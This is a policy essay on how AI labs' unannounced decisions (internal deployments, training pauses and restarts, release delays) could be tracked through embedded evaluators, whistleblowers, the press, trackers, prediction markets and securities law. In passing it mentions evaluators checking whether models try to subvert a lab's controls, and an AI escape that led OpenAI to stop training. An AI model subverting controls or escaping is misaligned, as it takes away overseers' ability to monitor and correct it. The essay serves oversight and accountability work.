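Rules that apply only at release could make the problem of secret models worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a model becomes dangerous when a company starts using it to build its successor, because it can then shape the successor's goals. By the time officials test that successor for release, they may have missed the best chance to step in. Testing also delays the release, which widens the gap between the models inside the lab and those the public can use, so fewer people understand how fast AI is improving. The post lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that could have this effect, though its author is far from confident that they do more harm than good.

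The size of the effect should depend on what a lab must do to release a model. Requiring a report that the lab would have published anyway is unlikely to make it give up a product's revenue. A month-long review could have a larger effect. If a lab has a better internal model every 60 days, a 30-day wait leaves the public half a model generation further behind the lab.

Delay also has benefits. The post accepts that it probably reduces misuse in the short term, and Anthropic restricted Mythos so that others could repair their software first. Delay also keeps rivals from using the model to speed up their own research. This benefit is harder to judge, but the author thinks it may be the biggest argument for delay.

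The most direct remedy is to make internal use a trigger as well. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that most of them used "deploy" in a way that could cover use inside the company. SB 53's definition doesn't cover internal use because it requires a third party, but the law's separate duty on internal use shows that legislators can add one. The post goes further for models that can do most AI research, proposing that companies release them before using them for that purpose. Few safety officials are likely to accept that, since it would put the riskiest models on sale first.

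Labs also have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves, with or without regulation. The objection is therefore a good argument against long reviews that apply only to releases, but a poor one against reporting.

### Governments as secret deciders

A government that learns of a decision early may start to take part in it. One source told CNBC in July that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving who gets new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The White House denies giving approvals, but after the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials negotiated with Anthropic for weeks before restoring access.

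If CNBC's source is right, outsiders now have to forecast the decisions of two secretive institutions. The government also has mixed motives. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June order covers, looks for software flaws to use against foreign targets, so it could benefit from having a powerful hacking model while others wait.

Monitoring does not always lead to control, because the body that monitors companies may have no power over their decisions. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under SB 53 to stop a release, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot block them. Monitoring is more likely to lead to control in Washington, where the same administration runs the tests and has shown that it will intervene.

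Another reply is that a lack of knowledge does not stop governments from intervening. If officials had understood Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sooner, they might have asked for something narrower than the June suspension, which ended up cutting off every customer. They might just as well have stopped the release altogether.

Publication after a fixed delay would help with either kind of secrecy. If governments had to publish each notice and each request to a lab after, say, 90 days, companies would keep most of the commercial benefit of secrecy, and forecasters would get dates to work with. The rule would need a security exception, which officials would be tempted to overuse.

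Official involvement has already made decisions easier to see in one respect, because more people know about them and some of those people talk to reporters. Officials told Politico about the request to keep models from British testers, and CNBC's report on access came from two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's October restart apparently involved only the company, and no reporter is known to have found out about it before OpenAI announced it.

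## Monitoring options for civil society

A nonprofit can't subpoena or fine an AI company, so it has to learn of secret decisions from evaluators the company lets in, employees who talk, or public records. These sources reveal different decisions, and some reveal them much earlier than others. The company can cut off some of these sources at any time.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that embedded evaluators need employee-like access, because testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that a tester can't check with access to the model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company's models run.

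Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-level access for METR and compared it to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

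A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but OpenAI gives each assessor only the access it thinks that assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

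| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, records and staff |
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors control their reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
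| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Assessors may say how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Delay | No veto; METR's November report came out a week after the work ended | OpenAI sees reports first and can ask for a delay |

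The rule on internal-only models matters most here because outsiders are less likely to see internal deployment than any other decision. Transluce will work with at least one such model but can report publicly only on released ones. Apollo Research does plan to report on internal deployment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will check, among other things, whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls while staff are using the models.

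*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the team may say so, but readers would not learn what the information was.

METR's part of the OpenAI pilot may be the most useful for studying pauses. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including saved versions of the model and the monitoring records. If those records are dated, METR should be able to see when the run stopped and started, but only after the fact.

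### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published the first large study based on this kind of access on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

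METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

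METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's work. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

This information affects forecasts of when decisions will arise, though it doesn't reveal the decisions themselves. For example, if a forecaster had used the old pace to predict that Anthropic's models would reach a dangerous ability in 12 months, doubling the pace would shorten that to six months.

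Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

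Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. This right was much broader than the categories it described in October, possibly because METR had begun the work in August. The next assessment will be a better test of the October terms.

METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

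METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who relied on the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from that threshold.

### Before the decision, but not in public

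An evaluator inside a lab can see a worrying test result before executives act on it. But the Anthropic arrangement gives METR the access of a risk team and doesn't include it in the chief executive's discussions, so METR probably learns of most final decisions when other staff do, which is still well before the public does.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise that ran from 16 February to 16 March at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos on 24 February, so if Anthropic followed those terms, METR knew of the model at least ten days before the leak on 26 March. The report came out on 19 May.

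The August pause at Anthropic is a similar case, since METR's team arrived almost three weeks before the public heard about it.

Evaluators are not free to announce everything they learn. OpenAI can ask its assessors to remove any non-public information, which would include an unannounced pause. Anthropic can ask for removal only of narrow categories of information, and it is less clear whether a pause would fall into one of them. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors may get a warning that the public does not.

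Evaluators also take time to publish. METR (2026) judged on 8 May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had miscounted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on later evidence. By 8 May, the model had been on sale for three months. METR's list of publications shows a similar wait after the August report, with reviews on 20 October and 5 November.

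### Whether evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

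METR takes no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepts free use of the models, and it has publicly criticised the company's evidence more than once. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but it doesn't answer the complaint that outside evaluators lack authority. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank without its consent, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to invite.

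The publication terms were also hard to negotiate. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets, although their leaders had just promised editorial independence. One measure under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators work, which could make other employees less willing to speak to the evaluators.

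### How much inside information adds

In *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post, Buck and Anders estimate the advantage of working inside a frontier lab. Buck's median guess is that it is worth as much as knowing now everything an outside researcher will know in two and a half months. Some lab employees he asked gave similar answers.

The estimate is low because labs have usually released models soon after finishing them, and because employees know much less about other companies than about their own. Within one company, Buck thinks a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Buck already hears a lot from friends at the labs, so most people would gain a larger advantage than Buck would from working at one.

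The figure of two and a half months measures information useful for AI safety in general, so it is only a rough guide to forecasting decisions. It is longer than every known disclosure lag in 2026. But the comparison with a crystal ball overstates what insiders know, because a crystal ball would also show decisions that nobody has made yet. In early August, an OpenAI employee could have known about the summer pause but not about the September stop, which followed an escape that had not yet happened.

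Buck and Anders expect the advantage to shrink while competition forces quick releases, then to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself. METR has often published its reviews two to three months after the reports they examine. By then, most of a two-and-a-half-month advantage would be gone.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

An employee can reveal any decision, including an internal deployment or a restart, on the day it happens. Companies can't completely prevent these disclosures, but they can make them very risky.

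On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job.

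Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or used one to punish inconvenient staff. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI signed its agreements with the four assessors about five weeks later, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

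California's SB 53 bars frontier labs from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law itself. It protects only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Many employees may not realize that it doesn't cover disclosures to evaluators or reporters. The largest labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

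SB 53 protects employees who report danger, but not those who only disclose a company's decisions. An employee who told a reporter that OpenAI had quietly resumed training on 1 October would have had little protection, because resuming training was legal. Whistleblowers will therefore probably reveal alarming incidents more often than ordinary releases or restarts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In a large case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Anthropic's staff gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company listed on the stock market, but it helps only if Anthropic has misled investors.

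### What the press finds first

Reporters are independent of the labs, and no company can revoke their access to people who want to talk. Of the 15 decisions listed earlier with their disclosure lags, the press was the first to report four: the internal use of Mythos, the plan to restrict it, the GPT-5.6 restriction and the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. The first two came from the same unsecured file store.

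Three of the four concerned a release. Reporters did not discover either of OpenAI's restarts, and Axios and others learned of most pauses from the company. This is understandable, since a release involves customers, partners and sometimes officials, while a restart may involve only a few research teams. Reporters also learned of staff fears before Anthropic disclosed its delay, but did not identify the decision from them.

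A newsroom can wait months for a second source and has little reason to report that nothing happened. Forecasters also need records of those uneventful periods, so they can estimate how often a rumoured release or pause doesn't happen.

### Trackers of promises and data centres

Public trackers are slower than other monitoring options but easier to run. METR lists companies' safety policies and compares what they contain. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to AI companies' policies and web pages. Such records keep old copies that a company can't delete, so they can show that it has weakened a promise, which may be a sign of a coming release.

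The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveys companies directly. In response to its July 2025 survey, OpenAI listed the outside organisations that had tested its o3 model and confirmed that some had received early versions. The answers came about three months after o3's release, too late to help forecast it. But a survey can cover matters that a company would not otherwise announce, and the institute can record which questions the company leaves blank.

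Labs can hardly stop outside groups such as Epoch AI from tracking their data centres, but this tracking shows only what a lab will be able to train, not whether it has started or paused training.

### Prices as alarms

A sudden jump in a prediction market can alert people that someone may know about a secret decision, even if the market's overall accuracy is doubtful and the trader turns out to be an insider. But traders bet mostly on releases, so a group that wanted warning of pauses would have to create the market itself and pay to keep it active.

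One common method is an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell and raises the price as people buy. In the logarithmic version, invented by the economist Robin Hanson, the sponsor chooses a number b that sets how much money it takes to move the price. Moving the probability from p up to q costs a trader

b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

In a prediction market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule with a liquidity parameter (b) of $1,000, a trader could raise the price of "OpenAI will announce a pause by 31 March" from 10% to 50% for about $588. If OpenAI then announced a pause by that date, the trader would collect about $2,197. The market's sponsor would lose at most about $2,303, which is inexpensive for a warning system.

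But a prankster could also afford $588, as could a lab that wanted to discredit the market. And the sponsor would in effect be paying employees to break their confidentiality agreements. A forecasting site that doesn't use money avoids paying for leaks, but gives insiders little reason to take part. For either kind, it is sensible to treat a jump as a reason to call people and check the other signs, not as a warning to publish.

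### What a listed company must disclose

Anthropic became subject to American securities law when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Parts of that law could help forecasters, but it does not require a company to announce every pause.

A listed company must report certain events on a public form, usually within four business days. These events include the departure of a senior executive and any cybersecurity incident that the company judges material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A large theft of model weights would probably qualify, but pausing a training run is not on the list of events.

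In its periodic reports, the company must also describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its business. Whether this includes a pause depends on the pause's financial effect. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $60 billion expects a new model to add $2 billion a month. A six-week delay would postpone about $3 billion, or 5% of annual revenue, which is around the level at which accountants often start to treat an amount as material. A two-week pause in some training environments would probably fall well below that level.

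A company is usually allowed to keep quiet. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone, but can sue if the silence makes something else the company said misleading. A statement like Anthropic's in August, that it would not need to pause its most capable models, now carries more legal risk, so a company's lawyers may prefer that it say less.

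Periodic reports can also arrive after a delay has ended. If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. If Amodei had not published his essay, investors might have waited until then to read about a delay that was meant to end in January. A prospectus has to meet a stricter standard, because buyers can sue over important omissions in it. If the delay was material and Anthropic's leaders had decided on it before selling the shares, leaving it out of the prospectus would have been a serious risk.

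The prospectus has already produced one useful disclosure. In an amended version filed on 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Errors in a prospectus carry legal penalties. The statement was a reason to expect more caution, and Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay 20 days later, though nothing shows that the two were connected.

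A listed company that tells selected investors something material must tell everyone, so executives can't safely brief favoured analysts about a delay. Executives must also report their own share trades within two business days, but trades planned long in advance reveal little, and insiders usually agree not to sell for about six months after a listing.

The same law gives evaluators another reason to stay silent. Someone who learns in confidence that Anthropic will delay a model can't lawfully trade on that information or pass it to someone who will. Alphabet and Meta, which have been listed for years, have similar duties, but a delay that would matter greatly to Anthropic's investors might not matter to theirs.

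### The options compared

| Option | Decision it reveals | How early | Independence | Can the company close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use, pauses | Early for evaluators, weeks or months late for the public | Partial | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Any, especially after an alarming incident | From before the decision to months after | High | No, but it can deter them |
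| The press | Mostly releases | Up to 12 days before an announcement so far | High | No, but it can restrict who knows |
| Trackers of promises | Changes in when a lab says it will stop | On the day of the change | High | Partly, by writing vaguer policies |
| Trackers of data centres | Capacity for training | A year or more | High | Hardly |
| Prediction markets | Mostly releases | Days, if insiders trade | High, but easy to manipulate | Partly, by policing staff |
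| Securities filings | Large delays, and risks the company expects | Up to several months late | Low, since the company writes them, but with legal penalties | No, while it stays listed |

### What a small organisation could run

Two or three people, with a lawyer on call, could cover some of the gaps without special access.

Civil society groups should first keep a log of AI companies' release and pause decisions, recording when the company made each decision and when the public learned of it. They would need to keep correcting old entries, since some decisions become public months later. Nobody can calculate a good base rate for pauses without such a log. A program could save daily copies of safety policies, model catalogues and securities filings, so that the groups can date unannounced changes too.

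The most useful addition would be to ask every lab, on the first of each month, whether its staff are using a model more capable than any it sells and whether it has paused or resumed any frontier training since the previous month. Many labs would refuse to answer, but a change from answering to refusing is itself evidence. Suppose a lab refuses in 60% of the months when it begins an undisclosed pause and in 20% of other months. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a refusal raises the probability of a pause from the 14% base rate to nearly a third.

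The group could ask embedded evaluators the same kind of questions. They can't reveal a pause, but Transluce, for example, has the right to say what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. Evaluators could publish this information monthly instead of waiting for a final report.

Three or four volunteers could then record a probability each month for a pause, a restart and an internal deployment at each lab, and score the forecasts a year later, when more of the answers are known. These forecasts would cover decisions left out by markets where people bet on launches. The lawyer would tell employees who get in touch where they can lawfully report a danger, before they send anything confidential. A small group should not hold stolen documents, because it could face a lawsuit it can't afford.

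On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause and its staff began using Mythos. The saved copies would have shown the removal but not the existence of the model. The monthly questions would have reached OpenAI on 1 October, the day it resumed training. An honest answer within a week would have informed the public roughly two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.
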